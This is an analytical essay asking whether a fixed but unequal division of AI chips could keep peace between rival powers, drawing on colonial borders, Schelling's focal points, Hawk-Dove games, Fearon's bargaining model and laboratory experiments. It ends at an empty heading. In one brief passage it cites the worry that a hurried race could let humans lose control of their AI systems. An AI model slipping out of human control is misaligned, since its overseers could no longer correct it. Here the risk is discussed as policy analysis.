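# Could a Fixed but Unfair Division of Compute Keep the Peace Between AI Powers?

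## The question and the ideas behind it

The Gambia is a small country in West Africa along both banks of the Gambia River. Senegal surrounds it on every side except the coast. Britain and France set the border in Paris on 10 August 1889, in the *Arrangement concerning the Delimitation of the English and French Possessions*. For much of its length, the line runs ten kilometres from the nearest point of the riverbank. The delegates worked from a British Intelligence Department map and were unsure of the ground, so they added one clause in case the San Pedro River never reached the parallel where the line was to leave it, and another in case that parallel missed Vintang Creek. They closed the border at its eastern end with an arc of ten kilometres' radius around the centre of the town of Yarbatenda. According to a footnote in the printed text, Yarbatenda was actually a landing place with huts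 that traders put up for the season.

The people who lived there had little say. When a boundary commission arrived in 1891 to map the line, local rulers resisted because the line sometimes cut through a kingdom. Three warships then landed men and guns as a warning, according to a colonial handbook quoted in Atlas Obscura's *The True Origin of The Gambia's Bizarre Borders*.

Senegal, much the larger of the two countries, has an obvious reason to dislike the border, because the fastest road from its north to its south runs through The Gambia. Yet apart from small changes by agreement, the border is still the one that the two empires drew. Both governments take it so much for granted that when they quarrelled in 2026 over where the colonial line runs, neither proposed to replace it with a fairer one. On 16 July Senegalese soldiers demolished part of the fence around a Gambian military post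 at Bulock, which Senegal considered to be on its own soil. On 29 July the two countries announced an agreement to resume joint marking of the frontier, according to the Gambian newspaper The Point's *Senegal, Gambia reach agreement on border demarcation after Bulock military dispute* (2026). They also suspended all works until the new markers show which country the post is in, an official of their joint secretariat said in allAfrica's *Le Sénégal et la Gambie accélèrent la délimitation de leur frontière commune* (2026). By late September a joint team had spent six weeks checking colonial pillars and planting new ones along nearly 30 kilometres, with experts from Ghana and Burkina Faso as witnesses, The Point reported in *Gambia-Senegal border marking gains pace as joint team ends 1st phase* (2026).

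Could rival powers treat a division of AI chips in the same way? Suppose one power holds 60% of the world's stock and another holds 20%. The split follows no principle and came about through export rules, early investment and the location of a few factories. The weaker power might still accept it if the alternative were a dangerous contest that it could lose, and the stronger power might also prefer not to seek more. This would be a status quo settlement, a written or tacit agreement that nobody will use force or sabotage to challenge an existing or otherwise obvious division.

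### Focal points and inherited borders

A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to notice it, even if nothing else recommends it. A riverbank makes a good boundary because both sides can find it, and ten kilometres makes a good distance because it is a round number. Neither has anything to do with justice or with who needs the land. Once a line exists, its existence is what people notice most about it. A government that wants to move it must propose one of many other possible lines, each with its own supporters. Game theorists have explained why such conventions can last without a court or a police force.

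*Uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess", is the principle in international law that new states inherit the administrative boundaries they had before independence. Spanish America used it first, in the nineteenth century. In Cairo in July 1964 the African heads of state pledged to respect the frontiers that existed when their countries became independent. A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) set out the reasoning in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, two former French colonies that could not agree even on the length of their common frontier, which one put at 1,380 kilometres and the other at 1,297. Until 1960 that frontier had been an internal boundary of French West Africa, where the government in Paris could create or abolish whole colonies. Under the principle, the boundary as it stood at independence became the international border, and earlier boundaries were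 not restored.

The chamber acknowledged that the principle seems at first sight to conflict outright with the right of peoples to self-determination. But it reasoned that African states had deliberately chosen to keep the colonial frontiers, because they needed stability to survive and develop, and because a general reopening of borders could lead new neighbours to fight each other. The judges looked for the boundary as it stood at independence and used equity only to interpret the law. They did not try to make the line fairer, because Burkina Faso and Mali had not asked them to balance the two countries' interests.

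*Uti possidetis* fixes a state's borders on the day the state comes into existence. The territorial integrity norm protects those borders afterwards by forbidding states to take territory from one another by threat or force. The United Nations Charter contains this rule, and *The Prohibition of Annexations and the Foundations of Modern International Law* treats the ban on annexation as foundational to the present legal order and as seriously at risk. The norm allows borders to change by consent, as when Britain and France agreed in 1904 to transfer Yarbatenda to France.

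A party can accept a division in this sense and still dislike it. Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, described such a case to the Security Council in February 2022, after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as states. He said that colonial powers had drawn Africa's borders in London, Paris and Lisbon, and that people with deep ties to one another live on opposite sides of every border. African states kept the borders anyway, he said, "not because our borders satisfied us" but for the sake of something greater, as quoted in Connecticut Public's *Kenyan U.N. ambassador compares Ukraine's plight to colonial legacy in Africa* (2022). Kimani was a diplomat arguing against Russia, so his speech is good evidence of how a government can justify living with an unfair border, but weaker evidence of why most African governments have done so.

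Respect for borders also depends on states being able to say exactly where those borders are. Goettlich (2025), in *Borders and long-term change in international order*, distinguishes the ban on conquest from the practice of defining territory by precise lines, which surveyors describe on paper and then mark on the ground. He traces that practice to the European colonies of seventeenth-century North America and finds no clear sign that it is weakening, even while Russia's war in Ukraine puts the ban on conquest in doubt. At Bulock, the governments had both a rule about respecting the line and surveyors whose findings they had agreed to await.

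### Chips, compute and frontier models

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers by exposing it to data, and running the model means using it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Compute comes from AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that draw many megawatts of electricity. Training frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, takes a great deal of compute.

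The two common ways to measure compute are to count chips and to count operations, the individual calculations that go into a job. A settlement would have to choose one or use both. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, then 10,000 of them working at full speed for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Twice as many chips would perform the same number in 50 days. The effect of a compute threshold, a number above which some rule applies, therefore depends on the unit. A cap on the operations in any single training run still lets the owner of more chips do more runs or use more copies of the finished model, while a cap on chips limits the size of runs, the number of runs and the number of copies together.

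Governments care about who has more compute because they expect AI to affect both wealth and military strength. According to the magazine Geographical, states have come to treat AI as strategic infrastructure, alongside military capability and energy security. A lead would matter more if AI systems could design their successors, because each generation could then arrive faster than the last, and a modest lead could grow into a decisive one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far beyond that. Some writers think the first to reach superintelligence could dominate the world.

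Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But a government could act on the danger even if it were mistaken about it. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence.

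### The contests a settlement would have to prevent

An unchecked race involves the mildest methods of the four contests, since neither side has to attack the other. Each side builds as fast as it can because the other is doing so. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in it. A country may race and lose. The race may lead to war by shortening the time for decisions in a crisis and leaving each side unsure how it compares with the other. And developers who hurry may cut back on safety until humans lose control of their AI systems, in which case even the winner would gain nothing. A settlement would have to weaken the motive for hurrying by giving each power some confidence that its rival will not use a pause to get ahead.

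Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to a decisive lead, its rivals would wreck its project through covert interference, a cyberattack or a physical strike on its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that such attacks risk military escalation. They also expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier, which would leave attackers with fewer obvious targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of attack as the basis for peace and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.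 A status quo settlement fits this second approach, although a power that signed one might still keep some capacity for sabotage.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and China has long claimed the island as its territory. A power that feared falling behind might try to seize or blockade the factories, or might destroy them to keep them out of a rival's hands. An agreement about chips would not settle the dispute over sovereignty. It could at most remove one reason for fighting, by assuring each side of an acceptable supply.

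A preventive attack is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. Unlike a state that attacks for gain, the attacker may be quite satisfied with the present, but it fears the future. An offer to respect today's division of compute will not calm that fear unless the division is going to last. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the development of artificial general intelligence could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Analysts differ widely on how likely this is. Sabotaging a data centre out of fear of future weakness would also be a preventive attack, and full war would be the extreme case.

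Freezing what each side has is only one way to divide things in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a deal on shares between the United States and China, made before an intelligence explosion, while both think their chances are even. The deal works like insurance, since a cautious party prefers a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything. It divides the future according to the odds, whereas a status quo settlement is based on present holdings or some other conspicuous line and so can be lopsided from the start. Another option is to halt the contest altogether, which the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would do in stages. The treaty includes methods for locating and monitoring existing AI chips.

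### What the analogy has to establish

The case for copying borders rests on three claims, and proving one of them does not prove the next.

1. Where states accepted existing borders, conquest declined.
2. It declined because they accepted the borders, and not for some other reason.
3. Compute resembles land in the ways that matter.

The historical claim can be tested by counting how often states seized territory before and after 1945 and how much they took, and by checking whether they respected accepted borders more than disputed ones.

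It is harder to show that respect for borders caused the peace. Governments may have lost interest in conquest because nuclear weapons made large wars too dangerous, because trade gave them access to resources without ownership, or because the United States protected existing borders. If so, respect for borders could be mostly a by-product of peace, and dividing the world's chips between rivals would not by itself recreate the conditions that kept the peace. The example of the Gambia doesn't settle the question, because Senegal may have left it alone out of respect for the border or because the road was not worth the trouble of annexing a neighbour.

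Whether compute is enough like land depends on why borders have held. If they have held because everyone can see them, then the visibility of chips matters most. If they have held because territory has become less valuable to modern economies, visibility matters little, and the problem is that compute is becoming more valuable.

Compute differs from land in some obvious ways. The amount of land is fixed, but the stock of chips grows, and chips wear out and go out of date. A border can stay in place for a century, but a division of compute has to fix either a number of chips or a share of the total, and the two soon give different results as stocks grow. If one power has 60 chips and its rival has 20, and both stocks double, their shares are unchanged but the gap widens from 40 to 80.

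Unlike land, a trained model can be copied. The thief leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for some time, whereas a government that loses a province knows it. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more, so a power can gain on its rival without acquiring anything that would be counted under a treaty on chips. Chips can cross a border in a crate, and a customer in one country can rent the use of chips in another. Private companies own many of the chips, whereas the parties to a border are governments.

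Finally, land is easier to observe than compute. The surveyors near Bulock could walk to a colonial pillar, take its coordinates and write a descriptive sheet that both countries would sign. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not the work going on inside it. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree widely about who is ahead.

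## How an arbitrary division can keep the peace

A line that both sides can see helps only if each has a reason to stop at it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling looked for that reason in the way people bargain. Most negotiations have a range of deals that both sides would accept rather than have no deal. Wherever they settle in that range, at least one side would have given up a little more, and the other often knows it, which raises the question of why anyone stops pressing. What one side demands depends on what it expects the other to refuse, and what the other refuses depends on the demands it expects to face next, so neither can work out where to stop just by reasoning about what the other is thinking.

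Schelling argued that people stop at places that differ in kind from the places beside them. A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can come down to 50% and hold there, because both sides recognise half as a place where someone might refuse to concede more. If he comes down to 49%, his opponent will assume that he is still giving way and will wait for 48%. Likewise, an army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe that it means to stay, and the enemy can advance to the river without seeming to want the whole country. The best argument for stopping at the river may only be "If not here, where?", but even that argument is unavailable a mile further back, where the ground is open and no point stands out from the next. A retreat to there would suggest that another will follow.

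Schelling tried the idea on an informal sample of people. He asked each of them to imagine commanding an army and to draw on a map the line their troops would occupy, without talking to the opposing commander. If the two lines overlapped, or left much ground empty between them, the armies would fight and both would suffer. Fourteen people on each side drew their line along a river on the map, regardless of what the land on either bank was worth. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

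An obvious dividing line, such as a river, can help governments settle a dispute even when they are able to talk. Schelling admitted that applying his findings to open bargaining would have been a guess if his only evidence had been games in which the players could not communicate. But he saw the same habits in real negotiations, where people split the difference, settle on round numbers and copy the terms of earlier deals that have no logical bearing on the present one. He also noted a strong pull towards the status quo ante, the position before the quarrel began.

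Schelling also found this pattern in the limits that enemies kept to in war. In the Second World War, the main powers fighting in Europe refrained from gas warfare against each other, largely by tacit agreement, although Japan's army used gas against Chinese forces. A different rule might have been fairer to one side or the other, but "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the fighting settled near the thirty-eighth parallel, a line of latitude with nothing on the ground to mark it. Schelling chose these cases after the event, and fear of retaliation could explain why the powers in Europe held back their gas, but it explains less well why they did not try a little and watch for the response.

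### The holder's rule

Schelling's account explains where bargaining stops, but it does not show that the side with the worse share does best not to contest it. Biologists worked that out for animals. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) used a game now known as Hawk-Dove to study why two animals that want the same territory so often settle the matter without a serious fight.

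Two sides compete for a prize worth 4. Each chooses to fight or yield without knowing what the other will choose. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury valued at −10, so each expects (4 − 10)/2, or −3. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes the prize and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each has an even chance of getting the prize, so each expects 2.

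| | Other side fights | Other side yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −3 | 4 |
| Yield | 0 | 2 |

Suppose first that nothing distinguishes the two sides, so neither knows which of them should give way. Let *p* be the probability that the other side fights. Fighting then brings an average of −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and yielding brings 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. Yielding is better if *p* is higher and fighting is better if it is lower, so *p* settles there. Maynard Smith and Parker give the general formula for this probability, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. Each side then expects 1.2, so together they get 2.4 from a prize worth 4. The rest is lost because both sides fight in 16% of meetings, and one of them then suffers an injury that takes away 10.

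Suppose that one side already holds the prize, that both sides know this, and that both follow the rule "the holder fights, the other yields". The holder gets 4 and the other side gets 0. If the other side fights instead, the holder fights back and the challenger's expected payoff is −3, so it does better to yield. The holder also does best by following the rule, because against a side that yields it gets 4 by fighting and only 2 by yielding. Nobody has to enforce the rule, since each side follows it out of self-interest as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

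The reverse rule, "the newcomer fights, the holder yields", works just as well. The newcomer gets 4, the holder gets 0, and a holder who resists expects −3. The division is arbitrary in the sense that nothing in the prize or the severity of injury favours either rule. Under the holder's rule, it also doesn't matter how the holder got the prize. If two powers adopted that rule for chips tomorrow, each would keep the chips it had, whether it got them by foresight or by luck.

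There are reasons to expect the holder's rule more often in practice. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest in which the owner has more to lose than the intruder, perhaps because it has already built a nest. Both rules were still stable once everyone followed them, but a population that began by ignoring ownership would evolve towards the rule that favours owners, not its opposite. The opposite rule also works badly when the same prize is contested repeatedly. Whoever wins the prize becomes the holder and must give it up to the next newcomer, so a province would change hands every time a neighbour claimed it.

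A feeling for possession may also help keep the peace. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, models this as respect for possession that can arise without courts to uphold contracts, and notes that many animals recognise a territory's existing occupant. One of his examples is the speckled wood butterfly, whose territories are shafts of sunlight in a wood near Oxford (Econlib, 2013). Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, had people play Hawk-Dove in a laboratory to see how much possession guides their choices.

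Butterflies do not reason about property and states do not evolve by natural selection, so applying the biology to politics requires a separate argument. In *Property*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) starts from David Hume's claim that the law of property is a convention that "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression". He asks whether people who care only for their own interests could arrive at self-enforcing rules of property without formal law. States are in a similar position because they have no government above them. In a companion chapter, *Possession*, Sugden (2005) uses the example of the oil and gas under the North Sea. Several countries had a possible claim, and most of them could seriously harm most of the others, so they needed a division that would be generally acceptable.

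An animal may be a holder one day and a newcomer the next. If it spends half its time in each role, it averages 2 under the holder's rule, compared with 1.2 under no rule. But a fixed division of compute may require the same state to yield every time. That state gets 0, so it would do better with no rule. It still yields, because a challenge would bring −3. The rule can therefore be stable even though one party would prefer to be rid of it.

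The rule also depends on a fight being harmful enough. If the loss from injury were 3 instead of 10, a challenger who fought would expect (4 − 3)/2, or 0.5, and would no longer yield. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein show that, in contests that the more persistent animal wins, either rule is stable only if animals do enough damage when they do fight. They add that animals in a population that follows either rule never normally show this behaviour. The peace therefore depends on a capacity for damage that nobody sees in use, and a rival may underestimate it.

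### Why small breaches matter

The economist Roger Myerson combined Schelling's idea with the holder's rule in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*. In his game, two people claim the same $20, and each minute of struggle costs each of them $1. If neither has a recognised right to the money, one equilibrium is for each to give up with a probability of about 5% every minute. The struggle then lasts nearly ten minutes on average, and each person can expect to lose exactly as much as they gain. A shared understanding of whose money it is saves the whole $20, even if the understanding is unfair. In some equilibria, for example, a bully claims everything and everyone else always walks away.

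He then has two neighbours play the game every day for the fruit on bushes scattered over a field with an old fence across it. Even if the fence is small, it is the most conspicuous thing there, so one neighbour takes the fruit north of it and the other takes the fruit south of it. One bush has grown through the fence. The two may fight over this bush every day, even though they lose more by fighting than its fruit is worth, because each believes that if he gave it up, the other would expect to take everything in the field. It is rational for them to keep fighting as long as this harms each of them less than losing all his fruit would.

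This explains Schelling's 49% example, in which a small concession is dangerous because of what the other side will infer from it. The same inference protects a clear line and makes people fight hard where the line is unclear. Maynard Smith and Parker likewise expect serious fights when contestants have imperfect information about their roles. For chips, the equivalent of the bush in the fence might be a data centre that a company from one power owns on the soil of another. The two governments could agree to respect each other's existing compute and still clash over which of them the data centre's compute belonged to.

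In a later essay, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) concludes that a handshake or a signature can transfer a house because it changes what everyone expects about who will claim the house and who will stay away. A treaty on compute could work in the same way. It would not need to create a force to compel obedience, provided that obeying was already something both sides could sensibly do.

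### The limits set by the odds of war

In Hawk-Dove one side takes the whole prize. Governments can usually divide what they quarrel over, so it matters how small a share a state will accept rather than fight. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, derived that share from each side's chance of winning and the losses it would suffer in a war.

Let A and B divide something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.7, and the war does 0.1 of damage to each side. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it will reject any division that gives A more than 0.8. Both sides do better than war only if A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8, which is called the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from A's chance of winning minus the damage to A, up to A's chance of winning plus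 the damage to B. It exists because war destroys something, and the two sides can share what they save by not fighting.

In the previous section's example, one power had 60% of the world's chips and another had 20%, so the stronger held three quarters of their combined chips. If these powers had the odds and costs of A and B, 0.75 would lie inside the range and each would prefer the existing division to war. An equal split would lie outside the range because it would give A 0.5 when A could expect 0.6 from fighting, even though half may be fairer and is the number most people think of first.

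Being conspicuous can thus help a division get chosen if it lies within the range, but not if it lies outside it. Myerson illustrates this with a game in which people sit in a circle and each write down one name, and all of them win money if the names match. If somebody puts a crown on one player's head, they may well all write that player's name. But if each player is paid only when somebody writes that player's name, everybody writes their own, however conspicuous the crown is.

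The width of the range depends on what is at stake, because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning. If the prize doubled in value while the damage of war stayed the same, the cost to each side would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 of the prize, and the range would shrink to between 0.65 and 0.75. The existing division of three quarters would then be at the edge of the range. This is a serious problem for a settlement over compute, because the more governments expect from AI, the fewer divisions will satisfy them all.

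Fearon's result also needs three assumptions. States must recognise that there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. And they must be able to divide the thing in dispute finely enough for some division to fall within the range.

If their estimates differ, the two sides may be unable to agree on a division. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, A will want at least 0.7 and B at least 0.4, and no division can give them both that much. Fearon argues that rational states should know that some acceptable division exists in such a case, and asks what prevents them from finding it. The danger is greater for AI powers because their strength is harder to measure than the size of a tank force.

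The more cautious the two sides are about gambling, the wider the range of divisions both would accept. Forethought gives an example in which the United States and China compete for 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser ends up with 1. Each government cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If their chances of winning are even, both would accept any split that gives each of them between 1% and 99%. Both would accept an equal split as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. No one has shown that real governments are this cautious, and leaders who believed they were about to win might behave quite differently.

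Chips are easy to divide, but what governments want from them may not be. If a small lead in compute gave one side a decisive military advantage, a 51–49 split would be worth much the same to each side as a split that gave one side everything. Fearon doubts that disputes are often indivisible in this way, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But governments would struggle to take turns at military dominance, because the side that held it first might refuse to give it up.

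Even when many divisions would be better for both sides than war, they still have to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes such a case, in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for a territory. If the two sides have different notions of an acceptable offer, the other side may refuse and war may follow. An obvious division reduces that risk only if it is obvious to both sides.

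### Three powers

The calculation changes when there are three powers and any two can overpower the third. Suppose A holds 0.5 of the world's compute, B holds 0.3 and C holds 0.2. B and C, with half the compute between them, could join forces against A, take everything and split it 0.55 to B and 0.45 to C. A might anticipate this and approach C first, offering to seize B's 0.3 and share it equally, which would leave A with 0.65 and C with 0.35. A and B could do the same to C.

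No other division avoids the problem. Any two powers could take whatever the third holds and share it. A power that holds nothing can tempt one of the others to change sides. If B and C have divided everything 0.55 to 0.45, for example, A can offer C 0.6 to desert B, which leaves 0.4 for A. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core, meaning that under every division, the members of some group could all do better by overturning it.

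The losses from war protect a division less well among three powers than between two. If each attacker loses 0.1 in an attack, a pair still gains whenever the victim holds more than 0.2. Protecting A's half would require a loss of 0.25 for each attacker, and even equal thirds would require about 0.17. A pair gains most by attacking the largest holder, which is a problem for a settlement that freezes an unequal status quo.

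But B and C have to trust each other. If C can desert B for A, B has reason to fear that breaking the old division will start a scramble of changing alliances. Suppose each power expects two of the three to end up with half each, with all three equally likely to be left with nothing. Each then expects a third on average, or about 0.23 after subtracting the 0.1 it would lose in the scramble. C has only 0.2, so it would prefer the scramble. But B has 0.3 and A has 0.5, so these expectations give both a reason to keep the old division, and C cannot overturn it alone.

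Expectations can also deter a power from acting alone. If everyone expects B to defend C, A can expect to lose if it attacks C. Schelling saw something similar in an old gang leader's hold over the underworld, where each man obeys because he expects the others to help punish anyone who does not. With three powers, though, this works only against a single attacker, because if two attack together, no one is left to help the victim.

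Expectations also can't do much to protect the division if B and C are confident that their pact will last. B would get 0.55 instead of its current 0.3, and C would get 0.45 instead of 0.2, so both would gain by abandoning the status quo, however much they respected it. Some expect superintelligence to allow a quick victory that the loser could never reverse. Such a victory would give B and C that confidence, because A would have nothing left with which to tempt one of them away. In a multipolar world, where several powers have advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest, a settlement would therefore need to draw a line that everyone can see and make it hard for any pair to win quickly and permanently.

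### Does a convention only record power?

A sceptic could accept all the arithmetic and still argue that conventions do nothing to keep the peace, because the strong take what they can, the weak put up with it, and everyone calls the result the status quo. A good deal supports this view. The bargaining range moves with the odds of victory, and Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that they could give no example of a difference between two contestants that affected neither their strength nor what they stood to gain.

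Historical cases are often ambiguous for the same reason. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Sugden suggested that the Cold War superpowers may have had a tacit agreement to give way in each other's spheres of influence. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. Both outcomes are consistent with the holder's rule, but a comparison of local forces would have predicted them too. The Soviet Union had the stronger army around Hungary, and the United States had the stronger navy around Cuba.

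The answer to the sceptic is that many divisions are consistent with the same balance of power. In the example with odds of 0.7, power explains why A does not end up with 0.5 or 0.9, but not why A has 0.75 rather than 0.65, a difference of a tenth of everything at stake. Both sides do better with either 0.75 or 0.65 for A than they would by going to war. To explain why one of these divisions has lasted, a government must look at what the two sides expected of each other.

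Myerson shows how much a shared understanding of ownership can matter by comparing two cases in which the balance of power is the same. In the first, a passenger gets out of a taxi, and the $20 she owes falls to the ground between her and the driver. In the second, a pedestrian who hasn't taken a taxi drops $20 in front of another driver. The amount is the same and a fight would be equally harmful, but the first driver takes the money and the second leaves it because everyone involved agrees on whose it is.

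One of Schelling's games gives some evidence that real people behave this way. Two players had to pay a tax of $25 between them and choose their shares without talking. If the shares fell short of $25, each would have to pay the full amount. Schelling told them that one had an income of $150 and the other $100. Twelve of the sixteen people he asked chose shares of $15 and $10, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. Sixteen people are very few, but the added details made neither player stronger or weaker, so the change is hard to explain if outcomes depend only on power. Schelling concluded that a focal point can itself give one side bargaining power.

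The sceptic is still partly right, because a strong state may be able to choose what everyone notices. Schelling observed that much of a negotiator's skill goes into setting the stage, for instance by deciding which figures the committee will see. Whoever chooses those figures influences the division before anyone makes an offer. A power with many chips will want talks to begin from a table of existing chips, while a power with many people might prefer a table of population.

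The two views also lead to different predictions about what happens as strength changes. If a division only reflected the balance of power, it should shift a little whenever that balance changed. A convention should stay fixed while it is inside the bargaining range and fail once it falls outside. Suppose A holds 0.75 and its chance of winning a war slips from 0.7 to 0.66. The range moves down to between 0.56 and 0.76, and B still prefers its 0.25 to a war. If A's chance falls to 0.6, B can expect 0.3 from fighting, which is more than it holds. The two might still agree on a new division, although Powell (2006) warns that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down and lead to war.

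## What makes a division stand out, and how much inequality it survives

Schelling tried his puzzles on small, informal samples. Economists have since run controlled versions, mostly with students, who usually earn money if they agree. Later experiments followed the design of *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), which used open-ended questions, such as asking people to name any colour. Some people could give any answer they liked, while others had to try to match the answer of a partner they could not consult. The second group matched more often, so its members were doing more than writing down the first thing that came to mind.

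They could have done this in two ways. A player can guess what will come to mind for the partner, which Mehta and colleagues call secondary salience. Or a player can look for a rule that singles out one answer, regardless of what either would pick if they weren't trying to match. For example, two people trying to meet in Paris can both go to the Eiffel Tower even if neither likes it. In a recent rerun, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were trying to match did far better than chance but still agreed only 31% of the time on questions such as naming a city anywhere in the world.

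### When the obvious answer gives one side less

In those games, players don't care which answer they agree on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich changed that in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Two anonymous students from the same class each chose X or Y. If they chose the same letter, each could win $5, and if not, neither got anything. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, reports that 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²).

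The researchers then made the payoffs unequal. If both players chose X, one got $5 and the other got more. If both chose Y, the first got more and the other got $5. The matching rate fell to 38% when the larger payoff was $5.10. It was 46% with $6 and 47% with $10, so all three rates were below the 50% expected if both players had chosen at random.

They went wrong in different ways depending on the gap. When it was ten cents, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did, as if each side were making way for the other. With $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the letter that paid them more. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large, and found that higher payoffs improved matching when the two players' payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal.

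Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Two players each had a base on a nine-by-nine board, with valuable discs between the bases. Each player privately marked the discs they wanted. If they claimed no disc in common, both kept what they had claimed, and otherwise both got nothing. The simplest games had two discs, one near each base. Nearness didn't affect a disc's value, but it suggested who should take which. In the comparison games, the discs were placed where nearness gave no guidance.

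The table gives the share of the available money that a pair could expect to collect.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Nearness gives no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness made a significant difference when the values were 6 and 5 or 8 and 3, but not when they were 10 and 1. It also helped in games with four or eight discs, including those where the fairest possible split was 6 to 5. With more discs, players could cautiously leave those near the middle of the board unclaimed.

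The two experiments seem to clash most where the inequality is small. With payoffs in the same ratio of 6 to 5, students choosing a letter matched 46% of the time, while those playing on the board collected 65% of the money. In both experiments, players chose simultaneously, could not talk and got nothing if they failed to agree, so these conditions cannot explain the difference in results. The main difference between the experiments is what the players chose. Crawford and colleagues' students picked from a list of payoffs, and the letter X had no connection with either player. On the board, players claimed objects, and nearness linked each object to one player. If this carries over to compute, "each side keeps the data centres on its own soil" should work better than a bare figure such as 60%.

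In experiments, timing and communication affect which outcome players settle on. In a 1993 study by Cooper and colleagues, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each of which gave one of them 600 points and the other 200. When they chose simultaneously without messages, they reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player chose first, even though the second player could not see the choice, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. A government that announces a division before its rival does may gain a similar advantage, provided the rival cannot respond with a division of its own.

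Both sides pay more attention to fairness when they can respond to each other. In a 2014 version of the board game, players had 90 seconds to see and respond to each other's claims. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that players tried above all to leave no disc unclaimed, and then to make the shares as equal as possible. Nearness influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good on both counts. Schelling expected such cues to work in open bargaining as well as in silence, but this result suggests that he overestimated their influence.

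If real talks about compute fail, each government still keeps the chips it has, at least until somebody attacks. It therefore has less reason than a student to accept a poor division for the sake of agreement, but it can also leave an existing division in place without agreeing to anything.

Whether a player can hold out for a better outcome also matters. In what the reviewers call the pizza night game, two people have to meet at one of two restaurants, and the same person will enjoy the meal more at either. Players agreed more often in this game than when each preferred a different outcome, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. So inequality itself reduced agreement less than the hope of a better outcome did. A weaker power may likewise find a lopsided division of chips easier to accept if no proposal that favours it is under discussion.

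### Equal shares of what?

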